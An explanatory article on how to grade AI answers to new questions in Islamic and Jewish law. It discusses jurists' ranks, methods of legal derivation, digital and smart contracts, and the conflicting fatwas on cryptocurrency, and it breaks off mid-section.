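# Grading AI answers on new questions that religious schools have not settled

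## What counts as a question a religious school has not ruled on?

Islamic law and Jewish law both grow as believers ask scholars what the law requires and later scholars collect, sift and cite the answers. Millions of people now ask AI systems such questions, according to *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a test set of 10,013 multiple-choice questions on Islamic knowledge. One way to judge the systems' answers is insider grading, which scores an answer by whether qualified scholars of a named school accept it as that school's answer. The grader doesn't have to decide whether the school is right about God's will.

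Suppose a scholar of the Hanafi school, one of the four schools of Sunni Islam, grades two AI answers about how to divide a man's estate. His only heirs are his widow, a son and a daughter. The scholar checks a manual of inheritance law. The widow takes one eighth, because the Qur'an gives her that share when her husband leaves children, and the son and daughter divide the rest two to one. The widow therefore gets 3/24, the son 14/24 and the daughter 7/24. The scholar passes or fails each answer by whether it gives these fractions.

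The man also left some bitcoin, which raises the question of whether bitcoin counts as property that heirs can inherit. The classical Hanafi manuals predate it by centuries, so the grader cannot look up the answer. He has to work out what makes a thing property in Hanafi law and then decide whether an entry in a shared digital ledger has that feature. Such a chain of sources, classifications and inferences is a derivation, and the ruling at its end ("permitted", "inheritable") is the verdict. A second Hanafi scholar with the same training may produce a different derivation.

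### Who can speak for a school

A school (Arabic *madhhab*) is a tradition of religious law with its own authorities, texts and method. A mufti is a scholar qualified to answer legal questions within a school, and his answer is a fatwa. Unlike a judge's decision, a fatwa does not bind the person who asked for it. The close counterparts in Jewish law are the posek, who answers the question, and the responsum, which is his answer.

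No single body speaks for a Sunni school. A mufti traditionally owed his standing to his teachers' certificates and his own reputation, and a petitioner who disliked one fatwa could ask for another. Some states have appointed official muftis, but these state officials cannot bind every follower of the Hanafi school. Jewish law has had no court with authority over all Jews since late antiquity. Its major codes, such as Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century *Shulchan Aruch*, have authority because later scholars and communities accepted them, and Ashkenazi Jews read Karo together with the glosses of Moses Isserles, who often disagreed with him.

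A scholar's ruling is not automatically the school's, and Hanafi jurists wrote manuals on how to tell when it is. The best known is the *Sharh Uqūdi Rasm al-Mufti*, which the Damascene jurist Muhammad Amin Ibn Abidin wrote in 1827 as a commentary on his own didactic poem about the mufti's task. ISAM's edition introduces it as the most comprehensive work of its kind in the school. *On reading two epistles of Muhammad Amin Ibn ‘Abidin of Damascus* lays out his order of authority. The highest level is the "manifest transmission", the core doctrine of the school's founding masters, which a mufti must follow unless later authorities have expressly preferred another view. They did so in seventeen cases where the school took the opinion of Zufar, an early Hanafi, over that of the founders. The second level is reports with weaker authentication. The third is later rulings on matters that neither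 higher level covers, which Ibn Abidin calls *fatawa* or *nawazil*. He ranked books in a similar way, with foundational texts above commentaries and commentaries above fatwa collections.

A ruling on a new case therefore has the lowest level of authority within the school at first. A grader who finds one Hanafi mufti's fatwa on bitcoin has found only that mufti's opinion, not a position of the Hanafi school.

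A ruling can become the school's position, but slowly. Hanafi jurists wrote whole books to establish which opinion the school prefers (the "preponderant" opinion) on each disputed issue. Darul Tahqiq's *Imam Qāsim ibn Quṭlūbughā on how to determine the preponderant view* gives two examples, the compendium of al-Quduri, who died in 1037, and Ibn Qutlubugha's commentary on it. The commentary came nearly five centuries after the compendium, with hundreds of Hanafi law books written in between. Bitcoin, by comparison, dates from 2009. Modern fatwa councils can vote on a resolution within a few years, but a council may seat scholars of several schools, in which case its resolution is not a Hanafi position.

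### Three kinds of question

A question is settled if the school has a recognised position on it that a reader can look up, as with the widow's eighth. New facts alone do not make a question unsettled. An estate with thirty heirs that no jurist has ever seen is still settled if the school's existing rules fix every share. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) compares existing tests, including MAWARITH, a set of generated Arabic inheritance problems with expert-reviewed reasoning.

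A new question is contested when individual scholars or councils have ruled on it but the school has no recognised position. For example, muftis have published opposite rulings on whether a Muslim may own and trade cryptocurrency.

An unaddressed question is one on which nobody can find a ruling by any recognised authority. One possible example is whether a man's heirs are bound by purchases that his automated trading program made in his name during the six hours after his death. The old books discuss a human agent whose principal dies, but perhaps no authority has yet ruled on a program. It is hard to give examples with confidence, because calling a question unaddressed always depends partly on how thoroughly someone has searched. A single fatwa in an unindexed archive would be enough to make this question contested.

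Most of the famous "new" questions are contested. Organ donation, IVF and cryptocurrency became famous because many believers had to decide what to do about them, and they asked muftis and poskim, who answered. A test maker who picks new questions from the news will mostly pick ones that already have many rulings, some of which may be in a model's training data. Unaddressed questions tend to be obscure or very recent.

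### The literature of new cases

Jurists have called a new question a *nazila* (plural *nawazil*) for about a thousand years. The word literally means something that comes down, and here it means a case that has befallen someone. Abu al-Layth al-Samarqandi, a Hanafi who died in 983, used it as a book title, but the genre flourished most in the Maliki school of North Africa and Muslim Spain. Al-Hīlah, in *Classification of Andalusian and Maghribi books of Nawazl*, explains that eastern jurists generally called their collections books of fatwas, while western jurists also called them books of nawazil because the cases had really happened. Some compilers gathered the answers of many jurists from many lands, while others kept to one region, city, mufti or issue. The difference matters to a grader because a single mufti's collected answers record one man's views, and only the wide compilations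 show how far his colleagues disagreed.

The largest work of the genre is the *Mi'yar* of Ahmad al-Wansharisi, whose life David Powers describes in a chapter of Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky's *Islamic Legal Thought* (2013). Al-Wansharisi fled from Tlemcen to Fez in 1469 after a sultan had his house plundered. A former student in Fez gave him access to a family library, and from about 1485 he took its manuscripts home and chose fatwas to copy. He finished in July 1496 but kept adding material until he died in 1508. The modern printed edition fills twelve volumes, and Powers estimates that it holds at least 5,000 fatwas by hundreds of muftis from nearly five centuries. Later jurists continued to compile fatwas. Hendrickson, in *Fatwās on Jihād from Premodern Morocco*, edits part of a multivolume collection that the Maliki jurist al-Zayyati compiled in the mid-seventeenth century.

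The *Mi'yar* records a dispute among jurists who shared a school and agreed on most of the facts. Around 1480 a scholar named al-Maghili demanded the demolition of the synagogue in Tamantit, a cluster of fortified settlements in an oasis in what is now Algeria. Maliki doctrine barred non-Muslims from building new houses of worship in a settlement that Muslims had founded. All sides accepted that Muslims had founded Tamantit and that the synagogue came later, yet eight Maliki jurists split five to three against demolition. Among the five, Ibn Zakri argued that a ban on building does not create a duty to tear down what already stands. Al-Mawasi held that the Jews of the oasis might have received permission to build long ago, and that the synagogue should stand unless somebody proved it illegal. Al-Asnuni, the judge of the oasis, argued that a Muslim authority must have let them repair their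 synagogues wherever they lived before, and that they kept this privilege when they moved. The other three answered that the rule was plain and that no official could waive it. Without waiting for the jurists to agree, al-Maghili offered gold for every Jew killed, and his followers attacked the settlement and destroyed the synagogue.

Al-Wansharisi copied the fatwas for and against demolishing the synagogues, then added his own comment in favour of demolition, a conclusion he called "indubitable and unavoidable". He considered the question settled, but one argument against demolition was that jurists had always disputed the status of such synagogues. Classifying a question as settled or contested may therefore already mean taking a side. A grader who passes any answer that a qualified Maliki accepts would have to pass both "demolish" and "preserve".

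### How insider grading works, and where it breaks

Insider grading has three steps: name the school, fix a reference answer, and have insiders compare the model's answer with it.

Naming the school matters because an answer can be correct in Maliki law but incorrect in Hanafi law. *IslamicMMLU* notes that a model has made no error if it answers from one school when the test expected another, so simple right-or-wrong marking is insufficient for Islamic law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tests models separately on the rulings of each of the four Sunni schools, and records whether they decline to answer as well as whether they answer correctly.

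A reference answer is the stored answer that the grader compares with the model's answer. Test makers have so far taken reference answers mostly from written tradition. Researchers assembled the 718 items in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) by hand from 38 foundational legal texts of seven schools. The comparison in *IslamicTurathBench* also includes a test built on 25 traditional reference works and another built on question banks about the Qur'an, the reports of the Prophet's sayings and the law. Some items in *IslamicLegalBench* require reasoning, such as naming the feature that makes a ruling apply or extending a ruling by analogy, but they also come from the classical texts.

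When a reference answer exists, comparing an AI's answer with it is fairly easy. A scholar, or a careful student with the book open, checks whether the two match in substance.

The second step fails on a new question. If the question is unaddressed, the test maker has no answer to store. If it is contested, he has several conflicting answers, and whichever fatwa he picks, the score will measure agreement with that mufti but be labeled as agreement with the school. The insiders can still read the model's answer and grade it, but each is now comparing it with his own derivation, so the test maker has to measure whether two such graders would give the same mark.

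### Which jurist could grade a new question?

Muslim jurists have long ranked one another by what each is competent to do. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) describes two of these rankings. Al-Subki (d. 1355) distinguished the theorist who analyses the body of law, the mufti who applies it to a person's circumstances, and the judge, who needs both the mufti's skill and a knowledge of procedure. The modern Syrian jurist al-Zuhayli listed six ranks, from the independent *mujtahid* (a jurist who derives rulings from the sources himself) down to the follower. The right-hand column below is an inference from his descriptions and not part of his scheme.

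| Rank | What the jurist does | What the jurist could grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent jurist | Establishes a school's method | Any question, but as a founder and not as an insider |
| Bounded-independent jurist | Works within an existing school's method | All three kinds |
| Restricted jurist | Extends the school's logic into unaddressed areas | All three kinds |
| Jurist of preference | Weighs conflicting views | Settled and contested questions |
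| Jurist of fatwa | Applies the school's rulings without full mastery of its reasoning | Settled questions |
| Follower | Adheres to established positions | Settled questions, with the book open |

Someone at the lowest rank in the table can answer the question about the widow's share. Weighing the published fatwas on cryptocurrency requires at least a jurist of preference, and the question about the trading program requires a restricted jurist. The top rank fits awkwardly because insider grading looks for a particular school's answer, and an independent jurist is not bound by the school.

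AI systems seem to be strongest on the questions for which graders are easiest to find. Omran and colleagues judge that language models surpass the follower in recall but emulate the restricted jurist and the jurist of preference unsatisfactorily. They reviewed other people's tests against the classical criteria and ran no new experiment, so this is more an informed judgment than a measurement. If they are roughly right, test makers need the rarest graders for the answers most likely to be wrong.

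Rank is also only part of the qualification. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist of the Shafi'i school, cited the earlier theorist al-Juwayni in holding that even a skilled scholar of legal theory may not issue fatwas without practical expertise, because he may not understand the case in front of him. That rule would disqualify a restricted jurist who does not understand how a bitcoin transfer works from ruling on one. But al-Nawawi allowed for muftis competent in a single field, so a test maker could reasonably recruit a specialist in commercial law for questions about digital contracts and someone else for IVF. The test maker cannot look up a candidate's rank, because no authority across a school examines jurists and assigns one. He has to judge it from the candidate's training and published rulings, and other scholars of the school may judge it differently.

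## How do jurists derive a ruling when none exists?

A jurist who cannot find a ruling in his school's books has to derive one from the sources, which Muslim jurists call ijtihad. He starts with the Qur'an and the hadith, the reports of what the Prophet said and did. Omran and colleagues describe how he first sorts these texts by strength. A text is unequivocal when its transmission and meaning are both certain, as with the verse on a widow's one-eighth share of an estate, and the jurist then has nothing to derive. A text is equivocal when its transmission rests on isolated narrators or its words allow more than one reading. New questions mostly fall under equivocal texts or no text at all.

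A jurist typically classifies the new thing, looks for an analogy or a precedent, and then asks whether custom, public interest or the risk of abuse should change the result, though not all jurists follow this order.

### Classifying the new thing

Jurists have had to decide whether Muslims may eat meat grown in a laboratory from animal cells. According to a hadith, flesh cut from a living animal is carrion, which Muslims may not eat. If a sample of cells counts as flesh, meat grown from a living cow's cells is unlawful, but if the sample is more like a seed, the hadith doesn't apply. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from many countries and schools, permitted the use of cells from a living animal of a lawful species, provided that the growth medium contains nothing prohibited, such as flowing blood, and that a credible authority supervises the process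 (*Academy News Issue N57*, 2025). The council evidently did not classify the cells as severed flesh, though its resolution gives no argument on this point.

When no prohibition covers something new, most jurists presume it is lawful, at least in trade and daily life. For example, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats developing and using AI as permissible by default, subject to six conditions, including a lawful purpose and honesty in use.

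A related tool is *istishab*, the presumption that a known state continues until evidence shows a change. The academy defined it in another resolution of May 2025 and added that it can only prolong an old ruling, not create a new one. Schools differ on its scope. If a man goes missing, jurists presume that he is alive, so his heirs may not divide his estate. In Shafi'i theory, the same presumption also entitles him to a share of the estate if a relative dies while he is missing. In Hanafi theory it does not, because the presumption protects only rights a person already has.

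### Analogy and the operative cause

Analogy (*qiyas*) has four parts: an original case, a new case, the feature they share, and the ruling that passes from one to the other. The shared feature, called the *illa*, is what makes the ruling apply. For example, a hadith bars a judge from deciding a case while he is angry. Jurists took the *illa* to be a disturbance of mind that stops him from thinking the case through. A judge in severe pain has the same disturbance, so he may not decide cases either.

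The hadith mentions anger, not disturbance, so the jurists had to find the illa themselves. The safest illa is one that a text states or that all jurists accept. If there is none, a jurist can look for a feature that would explain the ruling, check whether the ruling comes and goes with a particular feature, or list every feature of the original case and eliminate the irrelevant ones.

Elimination can stop at different points. A man told the Prophet that he had slept with his wife while fasting in Ramadan, and the Prophet ordered him to make a heavy expiation. All jurists agree that the man's tribe and the particular day are irrelevant. Shafi'is and Hanbalis stop there and take intercourse as the illa, so someone who breaks the fast by eating owes no such expiation. Hanafis and Malikis eliminate intercourse too, which leaves the deliberate breaking of the fast, so the eater owes it as well.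 (Hanafis class this step as reading the text's implication, because they don't allow analogy in expiations.)

A proposed illa must be observable and must not vary from person to person. Travellers may shorten their prayers, evidently because travel is a hardship. Nobody can measure hardship, so jurists made the journey itself the illa. A man who travels in comfort may therefore shorten his prayers, but a porter exhausted by work in his home town may not. Opponents can attack an illa by finding a case that has the feature but not the ruling, showing that the ruling would hold without the feature, or pointing to a relevant difference between the original case and the new one.

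These tests do not always leave one survivor. The best-known example is a hadith on usury that names gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt, and requires anyone who trades one of them for its own kind to trade equal amounts on the spot. Hanafis hold that the illa is being sold by weight or volume, together with being the same kind. Shafi'is hold that gold and silver are on the list because they are money, and the other four because they are food. The two schools therefore disagree about eggs and iron, which the hadith doesn't mention:

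| Exchange on the spot | Hanafi verdict | Shafi'i verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One egg for two eggs | Permitted, because people sell eggs by count | Prohibited, because eggs are food |
| One kilo of iron for two | Prohibited, because people sell iron by weight | Permitted, because iron is neither money nor food |

Hanafis also object to the Shafi'i illa for gold and silver on theoretical grounds. In the classical view, only those two metals are money in this sense, so the illa cannot extend to any new case. Hanafis reject an inferred illa with this limit, while Shafi'is accept it. A dispute about whether something new counts as money can therefore stem from a disagreement about what an illa is for.

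### Extending the school's own precedents

A jurist can also start from what earlier jurists of his school said, a method called *takhrij*. He works out the principle behind an old ruling and applies it to the new case. This is the work of the "restricted jurist" in al-Zuhayli's ranking. For example, IslamOnline's *Islamic View on Contracts via Modern Means of Communication* starts from al-Nawawi's statement that a sale is valid when buyer and seller conclude it by calling out to each other from a distance. On the fatwa's reading, the parties to a sale don't have to be near each other or see each other, a principle that also covers a sale by telephone.

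Takhrij seems well suited to insider grading, since the grader can open the cited book and check that the precedent is there, though they still have to decide whether the new case is close enough to it. Shafi'i jurists also disagreed about whether to attribute a position derived this way to al-Shafi'i himself. Al-Nawawi preferred the view that it should not be, even though it counts among the positions of the school.

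### When the analogy gives a bad result

When a jurist thinks a sound analogy gives the wrong result, juristic preference (*istihsan*) lets him set the analogy aside for a stronger reason, such as a text, a less obvious analogy, necessity or settled practice. Suppose a customer pays a cobbler to make a pair of shoes. By strict analogy the sale is invalid, because the shoes do not exist yet. Hanafis allow it by preference because people have always made such contracts and nobody objected. Al-Shafi'i attacked juristic preference as a way for jurists to legislate from their own taste. Jurists still discuss it. Sada El-Balad's *وفد الأزهر يشارك في مؤتمر مجمع الفقه الإسلامي بماليزيا* (2026), an Egyptian news report, lists it among the topics of the Islamic Fiqh Academy's session in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in December 2026.

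Jurists can base a ruling on public interest (*maslaha*) when no text supports or rejects the benefit in question. Al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i who died in 1111, held that the law protects religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. But he accepted an interest without textual support as the basis for a ruling only if it was necessary, certain, and shared by the whole community. Malikis use public interest much more freely.

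Jurists who apply blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*) prohibit an otherwise lawful act because it tends to lead to an unlawful one. Suppose a man sells a horse on credit for 120 coins and at once buys it back for 100 in cash. He has his horse back, and the other party has 100 coins now and owes him 120 later, which is a loan at interest. Malikis and Hanbalis prohibit the pair of sales as a means to usury. Shafi'is judge each sale by its own terms and generally accept both, unless one contract makes the other a condition.

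Custom (*urf*) mostly fills gaps, such as what "delivery" means in a particular trade, and a ruling can change when custom changes. The table gives each school's usual textbook position, though jurists within each school have disagreed. The row on analogy follows Omran and colleagues.

| Tool | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Central; can outrank an uncorroborated hadith | Admitted, with much weight on custom and public interest beside it | Only from a clear illa in valid texts | Only where texts are silent, within strict limits |
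| Juristic preference | Admitted widely | Admitted | Rejected as a source | Admitted in some forms |
| Public interest | Mostly through juristic preference | Admitted as a source | Restricted | Admitted |
| Blocking the means | Restricted | Admitted widely | Mostly rejected | Admitted widely |
| Custom | Admitted widely | Admitted widely | Mainly to fill gaps in texts | Mainly to fill gaps in texts |

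A Shafi'i grader could fail an answer because it relies on juristic preference, even if he agrees with its verdict, so a fair test has to specify which school's methods the model should use. A later section discusses whether two jurists of the same school reach the same answer using those methods.

### Contracts between people in different places

Jurists have applied these tools to digital contracts over several decades. In classical law, offer and acceptance must occur in a single session (*majlis*). If the seller names a price and the buyer walks away, the session ends and the offer lapses. The Hanafi rule lets the seller withdraw at any time before the buyer accepts. Shafi'is and Hanbalis also let either party cancel after acceptance until the two have parted, because a hadith gives them the option until they "separate." Hanafis and Malikis treat the sale as binding once the buyer accepts,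 and many of them read "separate" as the end of the verbal exchange.

Classical jurists knew of sales between people in different places. Hanafi manuals treat a letter like speech, and the contracting session takes place where the buyer receives and reads it. Alzaagy (2011), in *The Contracting Concept of 'Meeting Place' in Islamic Law*, observes that many modern channels deliver offer and acceptance almost at once, so they resemble a conversation more than a letter.

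The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up contracts made through new communication devices at its sixth session, in Jeddah in March 1990. Its *Conclusion of Contracts by Modern Means of Communication* (1990) sorts the devices into two classical categories. It treats telegraph, telex, fax and "the computer screen" like letters, so the contract is complete when the offer has reached one party and the acceptance has reached the other. It treats telephone and radio like face-to-face sales, so the ordinary rules of the contractual session apply. A person who sets a time limit on his offer may not withdraw it before the limit expires, which is closer to Maliki doctrine than to the Hanafi rule. Disputes about forgery or error fall under the general law of evidence.

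The resolution excludes three contracts and gives a reason for each:

| Excluded contract | Reason in the resolution |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Two witnesses must be present |
| Currency exchange (*sarf*) | Both sides must take possession on the spot |
| Advance-payment sale (*salam*), in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later | The buyer must pay the price immediately |

The reasons for the exclusions show when they might lapse. If a buyer can pay the full price by instant transfer during a telephone call, the stated reason for excluding the advance-payment sale no longer holds, and a jurist could argue that the exclusion no longer applies. The reason for excluding marriage doesn't fit every school, because Malikis require witnesses before the couple consummate the marriage, but not necessarily when they make the contract.

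The two categories fit later technology less well. In a live text chat, both parties write, as in a letter, but they are present at the same time, as on the telephone. If the chat is like a letter, no contract exists if the message of acceptance is lost. *The Time of Concluding the Contract in E-Commerce from Islamic Legal Perspective* (2012) raises this problem of messages lost to technical errors. If the chat is like a conversation, a Shafi'i has to decide when the parties "part," perhaps when one closes the window or when they change the subject. Jurists agree more readily that the medium itself is no obstacle. Bakar and Jaffar (2011), in *Sharīa and Legal Issues of Online Islamic Banking and Finance*, state as a basic rule that electronic form alone does not invalidate a transaction.

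### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically, usually on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Suppose a seller publishes a program that transfers a digital picture to the first person who sends the program 100 tokens, and a buyer sends them.

The jurist first has to classify the program. It may be only a machine, like a vending machine, that performs a contract the parties made elsewhere, in which case the 1990 rules cover how the contract is made. If the program is itself the contract, he has to find an offer and an acceptance in it. Publishing the program could be the offer and sending tokens the acceptance. The buyer says nothing, so the nearest classical case is a sale by conduct, where one person puts down money and takes the goods. Hanafis and Malikis accept such sales. The older Shafi'i doctrine required words, but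 al-Nawawi and others accepted whatever custom treats as a sale.

Cancellation is harder. The 1990 resolution holds a seller to his offer for the period he named, but he may never be able to withdraw a published program. All four schools let a buyer return goods for a hidden defect, but a program that has already run cannot reverse the deal unless its author built in a way to do so. Most buyers cannot read the code, so the contract may be invalid because of gharar, or excessive uncertainty. The tokens must also be a lawful means of payment.

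In November 2019, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Smart Contracts* (2019) confirmed the 1990 resolution and applied it to electronic contracts, but only those that are independent of smart contracts. It defined a smart contract as one that runs on a blockchain by means of cryptocurrency, and postponed a ruling on such contracts until the academy had held a specialised symposium and adopted a resolution on cryptocurrencies. At the same session, the academy's *Electronic Currencies* (2019) left cryptocurrency undecided because members had not settled what kind of thing it is. The ruling on smart contracts had to wait for one on cryptocurrency partly because the academy's definition included cryptocurrency. If the academy had defined smart contracts by automatic execution alone, it could have ruled on programs that settle in ordinary money.

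Individual scholars have already derived rulings on smart contracts. *The Shariah Framework for Smart Contracts, an Original Analytical Study* (Saleh, Halawani and Qatawneh, 2023) concludes that Muslims may use smart contracts that meet the legal requirements of a contract. Hamid Shahriari, an Iranian Shia scholar, offers a fuller derivation, which IRIB News summarises in *بررسی فقهی کاربردهای هوش مصنوعی، قراردادهای هوشمند و رمزارزها*. He argues that hard-to-read code does not amount to invalidating gharar if a user can understand the results of the deal through a reliable interface. He also argues that technical errors do not void the contract, but make the designer, the programmer or the user liable, depending on who was at fault. Twelver Shia jurists generally reject analogy from an inferred illa, and Shahriari relies on general texts about sale, consent and keeping agreements. A Hanafi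 might accept his verdict but not recognise the derivation as Hanafi.

The academy returned to smart contracts at its session in Putrajaya. Young Journalists Club's *نخستین نشست تخصصی بیستوهفتمین اجلاس مجمع بینالمللی فقه اسلامی در مالزی* (2026) reports that, in the papers, validity depended on consent, capacity, a lawful subject and the absence of usury and gharar. The papers also included calls for ways to cancel a contract and to compensate people harmed by an automated system. Sada El-Balad's *مفتي الجمهورية يشهد الجلسة الختامية للمؤتمر الدولي السابع والعشرين لمجمع الفقه الإسلامي*, a report on the closing session, mentions resolutions but doesn't give their content.

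### How an academy rules or defers

Jurists call such joint work collective ijtihad. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is an organ of the 57-state Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Its *IIFA Resolutions Ebook 2024* describes the academy's resolutions as agreed among the recognised schools of Islamic law. According to ABNA's *Iranian Fiqh Delegation Takes Active Role in First Day*, the academy's secretary-general argues that new problems now involve so many specialisms that jurists must work with one another and with outside experts. Some national bodies work similarly. The Islamic Fiqh Academy of India, whose scholars are largely Hanafi, devoted two of its seminars to the internet and other modern means of communication.

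On technical subjects, the academy may hold a seminar with specialists before its session, as it did on cultivated meat with the Saudi Food and Drug Authority in September 2024. Okaz's *الماجد* (2026) describes how scholars present refereed papers at the session, members and experts respond, and the resolutions are drafted afterwards. The council then adopts a ruling or postpones one. For Putrajaya, the academy compiled about 140 papers in twelve volumes. ABNA reports that 28 of them belonged to the two-hour opening session on AI and digital communication. That is just over four minutes per paper, so most of the argument must happen in writing.

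Jurists often postpone a ruling. Of the twelve resolutions that the council of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy passed in May 2025, three only postpone a decision. One concerns stunning animals before slaughter, on which the academy had held a seminar almost three years earlier. Another concerns whether a third party may pay the interest on a loan. The foreword to the academy's newsletter says that the council ruled on this question, but the resolution printed inside says that the council postponed it. A test maker who relied on the foreword would record a ruling that the council never made.

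In a May 2025 resolution, the academy called its rulings a "supreme Sharī'ah reference" for member states and told the religious boards of Islamic banks to comply with them. But many of the rulings list conditions without the reasoning behind them, which limits their use as reference answers. A grader who wants to compare derivations has to consult the papers, which often disagree.

### Derivation in Jewish law

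A posek also classifies the new case and looks for precedents, but he works mainly from the categories of the Talmud (the collection of rabbinic law and debate completed around the sixth century) and from later codes and responsa. Suppose someone asks whether clicking "buy" on a website completes a purchase. Under Talmudic law, a buyer must perform a recognised act of acquisition, such as lifting the goods, because agreeing on a price does not transfer ownership. Wine merchants used to mark barrels they had agreed to buy, and under Talmudic law the mark completes the sale wherever merchants customarily treat it as doing so. Karo's *Shulchan Aruch* applies the same principle to a handshake and to handing over a key.

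A posek can extend this line to the click, since online merchants and their customers treat it as closing the deal. But medieval authorities disagreed about whether custom can make words alone close a deal or whether a physical act is needed. The posek must then decide whether a click is more like saying "I agree" or more like marking the barrel.

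## Why have jurists reached opposite rulings on cryptocurrency?

Bitcoin has no central issuer, and its software caps the supply at 21 million coins. The owner of a coin controls it with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers.

A jurist who rules on buying, spending or inheriting bitcoin usually has to decide whether a coin is wealth (*mal*) at all, whether it is money or a commodity, and whether its price swings amount to gharar or gambling. The jurist usually also has to decide whether possible harm to the public, or the lack of a state behind the coin, justifies a prohibition by itself. Any of these decisions can lead to a ruling of "prohibited", so two muftis who give the same verdict may disagree about the reason.

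The table lists the best-known rulings. Most of the entries up to 2020 come from *Is Bitcoin Haram in Sharia?* (Al-Mansouri, 2025), a critique of the prohibitions by a doctoral candidate in Qatar who thinks many of them misunderstand Bitcoin. Rafii's *Fatwās on Cryptocurrency* describes the Syrian ruling, al-Qaradaghi's ruling and the reasons for the Indonesian one. The Indonesian verdict itself comes from *Kemenag Tegaskan Status Halal-Haram Kripto Mengacu Fatwa MUI, Ini Syaratnya* (Pratiwi, 2026).

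| Date | Body or scholar | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | High Board of Diyanet, Turkey's directorate of religious affairs | Depends on the coin | A coin is unlawful if it involves great uncertainty, a high risk of fraud, no guarantees and unjust enrichment |
| 2017 | Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa office | Trading bitcoin prohibited | It fails the conditions for a currency, involves fraud and uncertainty, and infringes the state's right to issue money |
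| 2018 | Mufti Muhammad Abu-Bakar | Permitted | Bitcoin is wealth, and people's misuse of it does not make it unlawful |
| November 2019 | Syrian Islamic Council | Prohibited in its present form | It is high-risk, resembles gambling, and no authority can regulate it |
| June and July 2020 | Shariah Advisory Council of Malaysia's Securities Commission | Permitted under conditions | Regulation can limit uncertainty and protect investors |
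| November 2021 | Indonesian Ulema Council (MUI) | Prohibited as a currency; a commodity must meet Islamic legal conditions | Uncertainty, wagering and harm |
| February 2022 | Ali al-Qaradaghi, secretary-general of the International Union of Muslim Scholars | Investment prohibited, in the mildest category | It has no state backing and no intrinsic value |

Diyanet's ruling, as Al-Mansouri quotes it, sets out general criteria and leaves readers to apply them to each coin. It does not state whether bitcoin meets them, so it is easy to misreport. Al-Mansouri notes that people had earlier attributed a blanket ban on bitcoin to the Turkish authorities.

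### Is a coin wealth?

A sale exchanges wealth for wealth, so nobody can validly buy anything with a coin that isn't wealth. Most schools count both physical things and their use, such as living in a house, as wealth, but classical Hanafis count only the physical things. Ibn Abidin, the Hanafi authority on the mufti's task, defined wealth as what people naturally desire and can store until they need it. He added that a thing becomes wealth when all people, or some of them, treat it as wealth. Bitcoin clearly fits the second description, because people buy it and save it. Its fit with the first is less clear, because there may be nothing to store except a number.

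In June 2026, muftis at Darul Uloom Karachi, an influential Hanafi seminary in Pakistan, ruled that cryptocurrency is not wealth. According to Dawn's *Mufti Taqi Usmani declares crypto-based purchases impermissible under Islamic law*, Taqi Usmani, a former judge of Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court, signed the fatwa with five other scholars. The muftis had been asked about books bought with cryptocurrency, which they called "merely the recording of fictitious numbers in an account". They told the buyer to return the books because he had never become their owner. In the case of an online course bought the same way, the seller still had his copy, so they told the buyer to delete the files.

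These consequences depend on whether the jurist counts cryptocurrency as wealth. In Hanafi law, a sale for something that is not wealth is void and does not transfer ownership. If the price is wealth but the deal has another fault, such as excessive uncertainty, the sale is only defective. A buyer who takes delivery then owns the goods, though he should undo the deal. If the Karachi muftis had objected only to volatility, the buyer would have owned his books.

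Another Hanafi seminary, Darul Uloom Zakariyya in South Africa, gave the opposite answer to the first question. It recognises cryptocurrency as wealth on which the owner owes zakat, the annual alms tax, according to Universiti Malaysia Kelantan (2026). Both seminaries belong to the Deobandi movement, which began in northern India, and they teach largely the same Hanafi books.

| | Karachi | Zakariyya |
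|---|---|---|
| Is a coin wealth? (first point of disagreement) | No | Yes |
| Does the owner of $100,000 in bitcoin owe zakat? | No, if the muftis apply the same premise | Yes, $2,500 a year at the usual rate of 2.5 percent |
| Can heirs divide it? | No, on the same premise | Yes, on the same premise |

The zakat rate, the row on heirs and Karachi's answer on zakat are inferences from each seminary's first answer. They show how much depends on that answer. The heirs in the earlier example, whose father left some bitcoin, would inherit it under one seminary's reasoning but not the other's.

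Bitcoin's lack of physical form probably does not fully explain the Karachi ruling, because Usmani has accepted the sale of some intangible rights, such as trademarks and copyright. A trademark, however, gives its owner a right that a court will enforce. The phrase "fictitious numbers" suggests that the muftis saw no comparable right or asset behind a coin.

Abu-Bakar starts from the same point as Zakariyya, arguing that bitcoin is wealth because people widely accept it, use it as a medium of exchange and value it. Jurists outside the Sunni schools have also based the ruling on custom. IRIB News reports that Hamid Shahriari, the Iranian Shia scholar who defended smart contracts, counts a thing as wealth if reasonable people regard it as wealth and want it. He does not require a state guarantee.

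Al-Mansouri thinks new transactions are presumed lawful, so the burden of proof lies with those who prohibit them. This presumption seems weaker here than he suggests, because a jurist who denies that a coin is wealth is denying that the sale meets a condition of validity, not prohibiting an otherwise valid sale. Al-Mansouri's appeal to custom is stronger because it addresses that condition directly, but it only persuades a jurist who accepts that custom can turn a ledger entry into wealth.

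### Money or commodity?

Suppose a woman sells one bitcoin today for $60,000, which the buyer will pay in three months. If bitcoin is money, she has exchanged one currency for another, and the delay makes the exchange invalid because both sides must take possession on the spot. If bitcoin is a commodity, she has made an ordinary sale on credit, which all four Sunni schools allow. Even jurists who permit bitcoin can therefore disagree about a particular deal if they classify bitcoin differently.

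Egypt's grand mufti at the time, Shawki Allam, held that a currency needs a clear standard of measurement, an identifiable source and general acceptance. The Palestinian Supreme Fatwa Council, which also prohibited bitcoin in 2017, similarly required a currency to serve as a unit of account, come from a recognised authority and have the public's acceptance. The council concluded that bitcoin was neither money nor a valid commodity, which meant it was not property.

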